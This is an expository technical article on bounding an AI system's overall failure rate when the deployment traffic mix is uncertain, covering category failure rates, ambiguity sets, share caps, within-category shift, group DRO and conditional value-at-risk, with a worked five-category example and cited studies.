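# Worst-case failure rates when the deployment traffic mix is uncertain

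## How a change in traffic changes the overall failure rate

A deployed AI system usually fails more often on some kinds of request than on others. For example, a chatbot might give a dangerous answer to one in ten million everyday questions but to one in five thousand questions about laboratory chemistry. Developers often report a single failure rate, the fraction of all test requests that ended in failure. This average depends on the mix of requests in the test. If users later send a different mix, the overall failure rate will usually change even if the system stays the same.

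A developer can only guess at the traffic mix before release, and the mix keeps changing afterward. The developer can compute the highest overall failure rate across every mix that seems plausible, rather than look for a single correct rate. If that rate is acceptable, the developer can release the system without knowing the actual mix.

### The quantities involved

A *traffic category* is one of the non-overlapping groups into which the developer divides requests, so that each request belongs to exactly one of them (statisticians say stratum). With K categories, the *category failure rate* p_k is the probability that a request drawn from category k ends in the failure of interest, for example usable instructions for making a toxic gas. The *mix* w is the list of category shares w_1, …, w_K, which are non-negative and sum to one. The *overall failure rate* is the average of the category failure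 rates weighted by the mix:

p(w) = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + … + w_K p_K

The *reference mix*, w0, is the mix in test data or recent traffic. Around it the developer draws an *ambiguity set*, the set of mixes to treat as possible in deployment. The *worst-case rate* is the answer to a small optimization problem:

maximize w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + … + w_K p_K over all mixes w in the ambiguity set

The overall failure rate is linear in the traffic mix. Moving a share d of the traffic from category i to category j changes the overall rate by d × (p_j − p_i), regardless of the other categories. Finding the worst case means maximizing this linear function over a set of possible mixes. If the set is convex (without dents or holes), a laptop can do this immediately for a few dozen categories. Choosing the set and estimating the rates p_k are harder. The formula also assumes that each p_k stays fixed as the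 shares change. A *within-category shift*, a change in the requests inside a category that alters its failure rate, breaks that assumption.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which uncertainty about the traffic mix has a small effect. It assesses a system in which three language models read a chemical's official record and vote on its hazard statements. The upper ends of the failure estimates were 3.4% for substances with one hazard statement and 6.9% for those with several. With single-statement substances fixed at 20% of requests, the upper end of the overall estimate was 6.2%. The paper then allows that share to range from 5% to 35%. The overall estimate is linear in the share, so its maximum is at one end of the range, here 5%, and is about 6.7% by arithmetic from the paper's figures. Not knowing the mix therefore raised the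 estimate by half a percentage point. The increase could hardly have been much larger, because the two categories' rates differ only by a factor of two.

### A running example

Rates of rare failures can differ far more between categories. For example, a hypothetical assistant with five traffic categories might have failure rates from 0.1 to 200 per million requests, a 2,000-fold difference.

| Traffic category | Share in the reference mix | Category failure rate (per million requests) | Contribution to the overall rate (per million) |
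|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 50% | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Writing | 30% | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Coding | 15% | 1 | 0.15 |
| Health | 4.5% | 10 | 0.45 |
| Laboratory chemistry | 0.5% | 200 | 1.00 |
| All requests | 100% | | 1.71 |

Suppose the developer's highest acceptable failure rate is 10 per million requests. At the reference mix, the overall rate is 1.71 per million, well below that limit. Laboratory chemistry accounts for 1.00 of the 1.71, although it makes up only one in two hundred requests. Everyday questions and writing make up four fifths of the traffic but together account for only 0.11.

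If chemistry grows eightfold, from 0.5% to 4% of traffic, and the other categories shrink in proportion, their combined share falls from 99.5% to 96%. Their contribution to the overall rate drops from 0.71 to 0.71 × 0.96 / 0.995, or about 0.69, while chemistry contributes 0.04 × 200 = 8. The overall rate becomes about 8.7 per million, five times the original rate and not far below the limit.

The overall rate depends little on which categories lose the 3.5 percentage points. It is 8.71 if they all come from everyday questions and 8.36 if they all come from health. By contrast, if everyday questions and writing swap their shares of 30% and 50%, a fifth of all traffic moves, but the overall rate rises only from 1.71 to 1.73. The size of a change in the mix is therefore a poor guide to its effect unless one also knows which categories gained share.

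If the ambiguity set contains every possible mix, the worst case is a mix in which all requests are about laboratory chemistry, and the worst-case rate equals the *worst-category rate*, 200 per million. Nobody expects a general assistant to receive only chemistry questions. To get a more useful bound, the developer has to rule out some mixes and defend each exclusion.

### From rates to failures

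The expected number of failures in N requests is N × p(w). *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this formula to predict incidents at deployment from test results. Its failure probability is an average over 90 equally weighted prompts, based on 9,000 generations per model. Equal weighting assumes a particular traffic mix, and the forecast is sound only if deployment traffic fails at the same average rate.

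If a single failure would be a disaster, the developer will care more about the chance of at least one. When the N requests are independent draws from the same mix, that chance is 1 − (1 − p(w))^N, which is very nearly 1 − e^(−N p(w)) for small rates. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) instead gives each query i its own probability p_i of producing the bad behaviour, so the chance of at least one instance is one minus the product of all the terms (1 − p_i). Averaging this expression over independent draws from a mix gives the first formula, so the mix affects the result only through p(w).

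| Number of requests | Reference mix (1.71 per million) | Chemistry at 4% (8.7 per million) | Highest acceptable rate (10 per million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.17 failures expected, 16% chance of at least one | 0.87 expected, 58% chance | 1 expected, 63% chance |
| 1 million | 1.7 expected, 82% chance | 8.7 expected, 99.98% chance | 10 expected, 99.995% chance |
| 100 million | 171 expected, at least one virtually certain | 869 expected, virtually certain | 1,000 expected, virtually certain |

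Over 100,000 requests, the growth in chemistry traffic makes an otherwise unlikely failure likely. Over 100 million, at least one failure is virtually certain under any of these mixes, so the mixes differ only in how many failures to expect. A developer who could not tolerate even one failure would need a far lower limit than 10 per million. To keep the chance of any failure below 1% over a million requests, the overall rate has to stay under about 0.01 per million, some 170 times lower than the example's reference rate.

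For a fixed number of requests, the expected number of failures and the chance of at least one failure both rise with p(w), so a single calculation finds the mix that maximizes all three. If the number of requests changes, the rate can rise while the expected number of failures falls. Suppose a million requests include 5,000 about chemistry. Most of the other users then leave, and the total drops to 125,000, of which the same 5,000 chemistry requests make up 4%. The overall failure rate rises fivefold, but the expected number of failures drops from 1.71 to 1.09. A worst-case rate bounds failures per request, so a developer who wants to bound harm also needs an upper estimate of the number of requests.

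The formula for the chance of at least one failure assumes that failures are independent, but the expected count doesn't require this. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) makes the same assumption, but only for tasks that each start in a fresh session. According to the paper, long contexts violate the assumption, as does agentic work, where one step's outcome affects the next through memory or tools. When failures cluster, the same expected number occurs on fewer occasions, so the formula overstates the chance of at least one.

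### Where the approach comes from

Software engineers had the same problem with ordinary programs, and they call a mix an operational profile. Musa (1996), in *The Operational Profile*, traces the concept to a 1987 book that he wrote with Iannino and Okumoto. Its purpose there was to make testing realistic enough that the measured reliability would hold in actual use. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, defined the profile as a program's inputs together with their relative frequencies, and told testers to select test cases in proportion to those frequencies. They modelled failures as a Poisson process, the standard model for events that occur at random at some average rate. The exponential formula above has the same form as theirs, but it uses requests instead of hours of execution time. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*,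 later gave a systematic procedure for working out a profile.

Testing in proportion to use gives the right answer only for the profile tested. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) examines how an upper bound on the failure rate changes when the profile changes after testing. In its simplest example, a program has a common root and two branches of equal length. Testers exercise one branch in 99% of runs and the other in 1%, and then users split evenly between the two. The bound rises about 17-fold. If the testers had split their runs evenly, the bound would not have changed when users moved to a 99-to-1 split. The bound rises in Bishop's example because one branch had few tests, whereas the chemistry failure rate in the running example is known and high. A developer may well face both problems, since a category with little traffic often has few tests.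 Bishop also showed that for some programs one can derive a maximum that holds under any change of profile, which is an early form of the worst-case rate.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) is one of the works that brought the weighted sum to machine learning. Its categories are tiny cells of the input space (a 250 by 250 grid in the worked example), and its weights are the operational profile. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues applied the weighted sum to language models. They argue that a benchmark score on a fixed dataset cannot measure reliability for users whose requests are distributed differently.

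The maximization has a separate origin in operations research. Distributionally robust optimization studies decisions that perform best under the worst probability distribution in an ambiguity set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit its start to Scarf, who in 1958 studied how many copies a newsvendor should stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Early ambiguity sets likewise fixed a few such summary numbers. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so these sets always include some that ample data would rule out. In the 2010s researchers turned to sets that contain every distribution within some distance of a reference distribution. The largest distance allowed is the set's *radius*, which can be adjusted. At radius zero, the set contains only the reference.

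The full problem in that field has an outer layer, choosing a decision, and an inner layer, finding the distribution that makes that decision perform worst. For a finished system with given category failure rates, only the inner layer remains. Kuhn and colleagues call it "nature's subproblem", and here the unknown distribution is a list of K shares. Other researchers work on the outer layer by training models to do well in the worst case. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, tried this on hospital records, treating changes in the make-up of the patient population as the threat. With few exceptions, none of their methods beat standard training for every patient group they examined, so robust training may not bring down a worst-case rate that a developer finds too high.

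### An observed change

An ambiguity set should at least allow for traffic changes as large as those observed in real services. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service, while personal use rose from 35% to 42% (Anthropic, 2026). The only other category is work. If the three categories cover all conversations, work made up 46% in both months, so a net seven percentage points moved from coursework to personal use.

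Anthropic attributes some of the fall in coursework to winter break, which students in some countries were on during the February sample (5th to 12th). It also reports that growing sign-ups from around February brought in more casual users. Personal use made up 44% of the newest users' conversations, compared with 38% for people who had signed up a year earlier. The seasonal part of the fall should reverse when term begins, but the part caused by a change in who uses the service may not.

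Applying this yardstick to the running example requires a choice between percentage points and relative growth. In percentage points, the observation suggests that seven points of traffic can change category within three months. Moving seven points from everyday questions to chemistry would raise the overall rate to 15.7 per million, well over the limit of 10. But chemistry's share would then be fifteen times as large, and no reported category on Claude.ai grew by anything like that factor. Personal use gained a fifth of its former share, and coursework lost a little over a third. If chemistry also gained a fifth, going from 0.5% to 0.6% while the rest shrank in proportion, the overall rate would be 1.91 per million. Anthropic's three categories are too broad to show which reading suits a small and dangerous category. A question about laboratory chemistry could come from a student, a professional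 or a hobbyist, so the share of such questions could multiply several times over while the three totals barely moved.

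## Dividing the traffic into categories

Every worst-case rate depends on the *stable-rate assumption*, that each category's failure rate stays the same when the mix changes. For example, the model must fail on chemistry questions as often, on average, after release as it did in the test, no matter who sends them or how many there are. Statisticians call the general version covariate shift, in which the observed features of the cases become more or less common but the chance of each outcome given those features stays the same.

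The assumption that each category's failure rate stays fixed would be almost exactly true if every distinct input were its own category, because the same system has the same chance of failing on the same input. But a label such as "laboratory chemistry" leaves out most of what determines whether the system fails. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, warn that the assumption may be too optimistic when unmeasured factors affect the outcome. Their example is using the type of crime to predict whether someone will reoffend. Income and location may also matter, and they vary between groups of offenders.

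### Two kinds of request in one category

Suppose that a tenth of the laboratory chemistry requests in the running example are for a synthesis procedure and fail 1,991 times per million, while the other nine tenths fail once per million. The average is 0.1 × 1,991 + 0.9 × 1 = 200 per million, as before. Requests for procedures account for more than 99% of the failures, but a developer who records only the category average can't see this.

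Failures sometimes cluster this way. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) filled question templates with many values and found that a small subset of them accounted for a disproportionate share of language models' failures.

| Change in chemistry traffic | Overall rate calculated from five categories (per million) | Actual overall rate (per million) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| Share stays at 0.5%, but procedures grow from a tenth of it to half | 1.71 | 5.69 |
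| Share rises to 4%, and both kinds grow eightfold | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Share rises to 4%, and only the other chemistry questions grow | 8.7 | 1.72 |
| Share rises to 4%, and only requests for procedures grow | 8.7 | 71.4 |

In the second row, the overall rate more than triples although none of the five shares has changed. No ambiguity set can guard against this, because it contains only lists of the five shares. If chemistry stayed at 0.5% of traffic but every chemistry question asked for a procedure, the overall rate would reach 10.7 per million, above the limit of 10. Even the worst-category rate of 200 per million would no longer be an upper bound.

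The calculation can also overestimate failures. If chemistry traffic grows because a university assigns its students ordinary homework, the calculated 8.7 is five times too high.

### Coarse and fine divisions

The developer could split chemistry into two categories, with shares of 0.05% and 0.45%. The shift inside chemistry would then be a change in the mix, which an ambiguity set could include. The same reasoning favours splitting those two categories again, and so on.

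With a single category for all traffic, there is only one possible mix, so the worst-case rate is always 1.71, and the developer is assuming that the overall failure rate never changes. With one category per distinct request, the stable-rate assumption holds, but almost every category contains a single test or none. Between these extremes, finer categories make the assumption more believable and the measured rates less certain. For example, in a single pool of 100,000 tests, a failure with a rate of 30 per million has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. If the tests are spread evenly over 100 categories, the failure rate within a category has to be about 3,000 per million for the same chance of a failure appearing there. Finer categories also tend to make the same change in traffic look larger on the usual measures of divergence.

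The best categories to split first are those where a hidden shift could raise the overall failure rate the most. If a hidden kind of request contributes c to the overall rate and its share grows g-fold, the overall rate rises by about (g − 1) × c. Requests for procedures contribute 1.00 per million, so they would have to grow about ninefold to bring the overall rate to the limit. All everyday questions together contribute 0.05 per million. Even if a small subset of them caused all of those failures, that subset would have to grow more than 160-fold to bring the overall rate to the limit. The developer can therefore leave everyday questions as one category if their measured failure rate of 0.1 per million is right.

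### Ways to draw the boundaries

The running example uses fixed topics, which have the advantage that people can argue about them. For example, a developer can ask a chemistry teacher how much chemistry traffic might grow when term starts. But a topic can easily contain requests that fail at very different rates. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro, 2019) studied the same problem and found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets of cases. The neglected subsets tended to be rare or poorly labelled, or to have only subtle distinguishing features. Developers can find such subsets by writing out a fuller list of subtypes in advance, reading through the errors for patterns, or running an algorithm that groups similar cases.

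The developer can also divide requests by user or product attributes, such as language, country or subscription type. Logs often record these, so the developer knows each category's share exactly, whereas a classifier that sorts requests by topic makes mistakes. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) provides some evidence that differences between periods and user groups matter, reporting that natural shifts in users' prompts go together with worse performance after deployment.

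Recorded attributes may still not capture much of what changes. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, analysed 680 studies from two projects in which 65 sites repeated social science experiments. They adjusted one site's results for differences in attributes such as age, education and political ideology, and used them to predict the result at another site. The actual result fell outside the prediction intervals too often, so people with the same recorded attributes must have responded differently at different sites. On a standardized scale, this remaining shift was often smaller than the shift in the attributes. A developer might therefore use the observed change in the mix to guess how large the within-category shift could be. But Jin and colleagues limit their conclusion to settings like theirs, where all the sites were trying to run the same experiment, which is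 very different from a setting where people deliberately look for a chatbot's weak points.

Clustering algorithms can find groups that nobody defined in advance. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) describes a method that takes the activations in an image classifier's second-to-last layer, compresses them to fewer dimensions and groups nearby points. The method can't separate two subclasses whose activations have the same distribution. In the paper's simplified model, a larger accuracy gap between two subclasses makes them easier to separate, but a gap of a few failures per million might not be visible in the activations. Clusters can also change with the algorithm's random starting point. For this reason, *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) averages over several starting points when it compares discovered groups with the usual division by attributes such as age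 and sex.

Some attributes, such as the length of a conversation, have no natural boundaries between categories. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) describes a method that doesn't need them. It fits a model that predicts the average loss (here, the failure rate) from the attributes, then finds the worst average over any subpopulation above a chosen size. The model is fitted on one part of the data and evaluated on the rest, with a correction for the main effect of errors in the fit. The method also handles combinations of attributes. In the paper's example, which predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, errors varied considerably across combinations of age and race, but this variation was hidden when each attribute was examined separately.

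A fitted rate is risky when failures are rare. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021) point out in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* that a fitted model may smooth over improbable regions where losses are high, and so underestimate the worst case. Requests for synthesis procedures, which make up 0.05% of traffic, are one such region.

For rare and dangerous failures, named topics are probably the best starting point, because the developer will have to defend a limit on each category's share of traffic. Clusters and recorded attributes can then suggest where to split a topic. If the developer draws boundaries around observed failures, they need to measure the failure rates in the resulting categories with new tests. Otherwise some categories will look dangerous only because a few failures happened to occur close together.

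### Requests missing from the tests

Some requests will fit none of the named categories, so a division needs a residual category for them. Without one, the classifier has to put each new kind of request into an existing category, which changes that category's failure rate. The residual category has the least trustworthy failure rate, because new uses of the system go there first and may have little in common with the "other" requests in the test.

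A developer can estimate the failure rate under a new mix by reweighting each test request by its category's share ratio. This fails for any kind of request missing from the test data, because there is nothing to reweight and the share ratio involves a division by zero. In an example from Subbaswamy and colleagues, data from an emergency department can't show how a hospital model would perform in intensive care, where some events occur that never occur in an emergency department. The same problem affects attempts to measure within-category shift. According to *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026), the usual measure of a shift in outcomes for given inputs is ill-defined and can't be estimated when the two datasets cover different inputs.

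The developer has to assume a failure rate for untested requests. Suppose they make up 1% of the running example's traffic. If they always fail, the overall rate is above 10,000 per million. To stay under the limit in that case, untested requests could make up only about eight in every million. If they fail as often as chemistry questions, the overall rate is 0.99 × 1.71 + 0.01 × 200, or 3.7 per million. The first rate is more than 2,000 times the second, and the developer has no test results for choosing between the two assumptions.

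In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, OpenAI researchers Sheahan and Carroll (2026) studied how well failure rates in one body of traffic predict those in another. They sampled about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from April 2023 to May 2024 whose users had agreed to share their conversations. They had five recent OpenAI models write a new final reply to each conversation, and a language model graded the replies for 19 kinds of failure. The researchers compared the resulting rates with those in actual ChatGPT traffic.

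For three of the models, the predictions were within roughly a factor of three on average, even though the conversations were two to three years old. Across all the models, 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller average error with OpenAI's own recent traffic (1.75-fold) than with WildChat (2.44-fold).

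The study's 19 tracked categories are kinds of failure, such as sexual content or lying about tools, rather than kinds of traffic, and each rate is an average over all the conversations. The results therefore show how much an average changes when the traffic changes, but they don't separate the effect of a different mix from that of within-category shift. Testing the stable-rate assumption would require dividing both sets of conversations by topic and comparing the failure rates for each topic.

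Errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of failure tied to agentic use than for the other 13. This gap seems to come from missing requests, since WildChat has little agentic use and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. But 37 may exaggerate the typical gap, perhaps because a few very large errors dominate the raw average. Sheahan and Carroll report a mean error of only 3.6-fold for the eight kinds of misalignment they tracked, which include all six agentic ones. The study also provides little evidence about failures as rare as those in the running example, because one failure in 100,000 conversations is already a rate of 10 per million.

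### Checking a division

A developer can test the stable-rate assumption by splitting a category further, such as by time, language or user group, and comparing the failure rates of the parts. Suppose a million chemistry tests, half in English and half in other languages, produce 200 failures. If language makes no difference, each half should have about 100, and chance alone would typically make the two counts differ by about 14. A split of 130 to 70 would be strong evidence that the category mixes requests with different failure rates. The developer could then divide chemistry by language or look for what causes the gap.

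The test works only if there are enough failures to compare. At 0.2 failures per million, a million writing requests would probably produce none. And a good result applies only to the attributes the developer tried. If requests for synthesis procedures are equally common in every language, splitting by language will never reveal them.

A developer who tries many splits will find some apparent differences by chance. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents a method for finding subgroups on which a model's performance has declined. The method requires an expert to set a minimum subgroup size and a minimum shift in advance, which limits the search to differences large enough to matter.

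After release, the developer can also separate the effect of a new mix from the effect of new failure rates. Suppose chemistry's share doubles to 1% while its failure rate doubles to 400 per million. The overall rate rises from 1.71 to 4.71 per million. With the old failure rates, the new mix would have given 2.71, so the mix accounts for 1.0 of the increase and within-category shift for the other 2.0. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* starts from the same breakdown. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) compares the old and new rates only on kinds of input that occur in both sets of data, because one of the two rates is unknown for any other kind.

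### Letting part of the distribution shift

A developer who doubts the stable-rate assumption can relax it for one feature at a time. Subbaswamy and colleagues divide the variables into three groups. The first keeps its distribution, the distribution of the second given the first may change, and the third depends on the other two as before. In a hospital, for example, doctors might order more blood tests for the same patients. The method searches for the worst-performing subset of a chosen size that has the same patient make-up as the full data.

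They tried this on a model for diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Doctors ordered a certain laboratory test for 11% of patients at the first hospital and 23% at a second. Using 10,000 patients from the first hospital, the researchers chose a subset size, 39% of the data, so that the worst subset also had an ordering rate of 23%. The model's estimated accuracy on that subset roughly matched its actual accuracy at the second hospital, and doubling the ordering rate did little harm to accuracy.

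The experiment is a favourable case because the two hospitals belonged to the same network and had similar patients. Li and colleagues also dispute the proof behind the estimator. They argue that the estimator doesn't remove the bias from errors in the fitted quantities, which casts doubt on its confidence intervals.

Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, object that it is hard to choose a sensible subset size. In their simulated testing problem, any size below 27% gives an absurd worst case in which doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones. They instead limit the change in the testing rate directly, by adding a number δ of limited size to its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of a test. In the simulation, doctors test 27% of healthy and 73% of sick patients. Adding 1 to both log-odds raises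 these rates to 50% and 88%, so sick patients remain more likely to get a test.

Thams and colleagues then applied the method to a classifier that identifies gender from computer-generated images of faces. They allowed bounded changes in how attributes such as baldness and lipstick occur together, described by 31 numbers with a combined size of at most 2. The worst change the method found reduced accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4%, averaged over 100 simulations. They also drew 400 random changes of the same size, and none reduced accuracy as much as a typical change chosen by the method. The worst-case drop depends heavily on the size limit. With a limit of 8, accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on average.

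The same approach works for the running example if the developer records which chemistry questions ask for a synthesis procedure. These questions start at 10% of chemistry traffic. Adding 1 to the log-odds of that share raises it to 23%, which raises chemistry's failure rate to about 463 per million and the overall rate to 3.0 per million. If chemistry also grows to 4% of all traffic, the overall rate reaches 19 per million, almost twice the limit.

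Both methods need data on the feature that shifts, and Thams and colleagues warn that the result will be too optimistic if the chosen shifts leave out important real changes. A developer who has recorded whether a question asks for a procedure could split chemistry into two categories. When the feature is unknown, a developer can make a cruder allowance by assuming a maximum factor by which any category's failure rate could rise, because the worst-case rate can't rise by more than that factor either. At the reference mix, the failure rates could all rise 5.8-fold before the overall rate reached the limit. With chemistry at 4% of traffic, the overall rate would reach the limit after a rise of only 15%.

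## Limits on category shares, and the worst category

The largest ambiguity set contains every possible mix. Its worst-case rate is the largest category failure rate, and the proof takes one line. Call that largest rate p_max. Because the shares are non-negative and sum to one,

p(w) = w_1 p_1 + … + w_K p_K ≤ w_1 p_max + … + w_K p_max = p_max

If all traffic falls in the worst category, the failure rate equals that category's rate, p_max, so no smaller bound holds for every mix. In the running example, p_max is 200 per million, 117 times the reference rate and 20 times the limit.

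The calculation doesn't use the reference mix or any forecast of traffic, so errors in those can't affect the bound. But the bound depends only on the worst category, chemistry, so it would stay at 200 per million even if the developer eliminated all failures in the other four. Blocking all chemistry questions instead would lower it to the rate for health, 10 per million, which is exactly the limit.

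The bound also depends on how finely the developer divides the traffic. Splitting chemistry into requests for synthesis procedures and all other chemistry questions raises the worst-category rate from 200 to 1,991 per million, although the system is the same. Splitting a category can never lower the worst-category rate, because at least one part of the worst category must fail at least as often as the whole. Worst-category rates for two systems are therefore comparable only if they are calculated with the same categories.

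### When to allow every mix

Someone who wants instructions for a toxic gas will ask about chemistry rather than send a representative mix of requests, so they will face the chemistry failure rate, not the overall one. Allowing every mix is also reasonable when a developer sells access to other companies, because one customer might build a product that receives only chemistry questions. In both cases the bound holds only if the requests resemble the chemistry tests. A person looking for failures would probably ask for procedures, so their failure rate would be closer to 1,991 than to 200.

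The set is usually far too large for the traffic of a whole service. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests, of which 0.5% are about chemistry. Attackers would have to add about 3.6 million chemistry requests to raise that share to 4%, and about 99 million to raise it to half. A script could send 99 million requests, but a developer could rule that out by limiting requests per account.

In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) call the set of all mixes "a stress test". They argue that a claim about deployment needs a set with an outside justification, and that choosing a convenient set after seeing the results changes the claim. A developer who calculates a worst case of 200 and then removes mixes until it falls below 10 has learned only which mixes would be acceptable.

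Checking the categories one at a time is enough here only because the overall failure rate is linear in the mix. It isn't enough for some other measures, such as AUROC, which developers often use to judge failure detectors. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen success. The failure and the success can come from different categories, so the overall AUROC isn't a weighted average of the category values. Movahhedrad and colleagues compared 35 ways of scoring a language model's uncertainty on four sets of questions. They found 66 pairs in which one method did better than the other on each set separately but worse on some mix of the four.

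### Training against the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) uses the same set of mixes to train a model. It minimizes the loss on the group with the highest loss, rather than the average loss as in ordinary training. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises the weights of groups with high losses, so the model learns more from them.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested group DRO on photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Most waterbirds appeared over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed one over land. An ordinarily trained network classified 97.3% of test images correctly, but only 60.0% in its worst group. With the usual training settings, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 76.9%, but on a dataset of celebrity faces worst-group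 accuracy was 41.1% with or without it. The networks could fit nearly every training image, so even the worst group's training loss was close to zero, leaving group DRO almost no loss to reduce.

Group DRO worked much better with a strong penalty that kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. Accuracy in the worst bird group reached 84.6%, compared with 21.3% for ordinary training with the same penalty. But Pfohl and colleagues found that such methods rarely improved their hospital models, and they suggest that improving results for a patient group may require more data or less noisy data. The results may differ because Sagawa and colleagues built their groups around a known misleading cue, the image background.

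A developer evaluating a finished system doesn't need these methods, because the category failure rates are already fixed and the worst-case rate is the largest of them. The bird experiment shows why those rates must be measured on fresh tests. The ordinary network classified every training image in its worst group correctly, yet failed on 40% of that group's test images. The worst category also often has the fewest tests, so its measured rate needs an allowance for error.

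### Capping the growth of each category

A developer who rules out a chemistry-only mix has to say how much chemistry's share could grow. The simplest rule caps each category's share at the same multiple c of its reference share, so that w_k ≤ c × w0_k. With c = 1, only the reference mix is allowed, because no category can grow and the shares must sum to 1.

A greedy procedure finds the worst-case mix. It gives the worst category the largest share its cap allows, does the same for the next worst, and continues until the shares reach 100%. No allowed mix has a higher failure rate, because any other mix leaves a category below its cap while a better category holds traffic. Moving that traffic to the worse category would never lower the overall rate.

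| Cap on share ratios | Chemistry | Health | Coding | Writing | Everyday | Worst-case rate (per million) | Multiple of reference rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 4.5% | 15% | 30% | 50% | 1.71 | 1 |
| 2 | 1% | 9% | 30% | 60% | 0% | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 2% | 18% | 60% | 20% | 0% | 6.4 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 4% | 36% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 12.2 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 29.0 | 17 |
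| 200 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 200 | 117 |

When each category's share of traffic is capped at eight times its original level, the worst-case failure rate is above the limit of 10. When chemistry alone grew eightfold and the other categories shrank in proportion, the overall rate was 8.7. The difference comes mostly from health, which the cap allows to grow from 4.5% to 36% of traffic.

The worst mix for a cap of 8 contains no everyday questions and no writing, which is implausible for a general assistant. But if the developer requires both categories to keep at least half their reference shares, the worst-case rate drops only from 12.2 to 11.9, because they displace coding traffic, which also rarely fails. The eightfold growth in health traffic deserves more scrutiny than the absence of these two categories.

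A single cap for every category is convenient but hard to defend, because a small category's share of traffic can multiply more easily than a large one's. Everyday questions already make up half of all traffic, so their share can at most double. The greedy procedure also works with a separate cap for each category. If chemistry's share can grow eightfold and every other share can at most double, the worst-case rate is 9.3 per million, slightly below the limit.

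### Why a cap of c raises the rate at most c-fold

The table's last column never exceeds the cap. This holds for any failure rates, because they can't be negative:

p(w) = w_1 p_1 + … + w_K p_K ≤ c × (w0_1 p_1 + … + w0_K p_K) = c × p(w0)

For a cap of 8, this gives 8 × 1.71 = 13.7 per million, not much more than the exact 12.2. The developer can calculate it knowing only the cap and the overall failure rate at the reference mix. The figures are close here because most failures come from two small categories, and both can grow eightfold before the shares reach 100%. Knowing the five separate rates therefore adds little once the developer has chosen the cap, although they may help in choosing it.

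The c-fold bound also holds for any division of the traffic. Splitting chemistry in two raised the worst-category rate almost tenfold, but with a cap of 8 the worst-case rate remains 12.2. If no kind of request's share of traffic grows more than c-fold, including kinds the developer has never identified, the overall failure rate can't rise more than c-fold. This covers shifts in the mix of existing kinds of request within a category, but not new kinds of request, whose share ratio would be infinite.

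That assumption is much stronger than a cap on the five named categories. In the earlier case, chemistry grew eightfold only through requests for procedures, so those requests grew 71-fold and the actual overall rate reached 71.4 per million.

### The average over the worst traffic

Under a cap of c, the worst-case rate equals the average failure rate over the worst 1/c of the reference traffic, with categories ranked by failure rate. For a cap of 8, the worst eighth (12.5%) consists of all the chemistry (0.5%), all the health questions (4.5%) and half of the coding (7.5%). Together they contribute 1.00 + 0.45 + 0.075 = 1.525 failures per million requests in the total reference traffic. Dividing by 0.125 gives 12.2 failures per million requests within that eighth. This matches the earlier answer because the greedy procedure multiplied these three shares by eight.

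Financial analysts use the same quantity, under the name *conditional value-at-risk*, for the average loss in the worst fraction of outcomes. The fraction is usually written α, here equal to 1/c. Li and colleagues use a formula that gives the answer without ranking the traffic by hand:

worst-case rate = the minimum over η of [ η + (1/α) × the reference average of max(p − η, 0) ]

Here p is the failure rate of the category a request belongs to, and η is a threshold. Only failure rates above the threshold add to the average. With α = 1/8, the best threshold is the coding rate of 1 per million. The chemistry rate exceeds it by 199 per million and the health rate by 9 per million, so the formula gives 1 + 8 × (0.005 × 199 + 0.045 × 9) = 12.2 per million.

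In general, the best threshold is the failure rate at the edge of the worst fraction, where the greedy procedure has no traffic left to assign. Any other threshold gives an upper bound, which makes the formula easy to check. For example, a threshold of zero gives 8 × 1.71, the c-fold bound.

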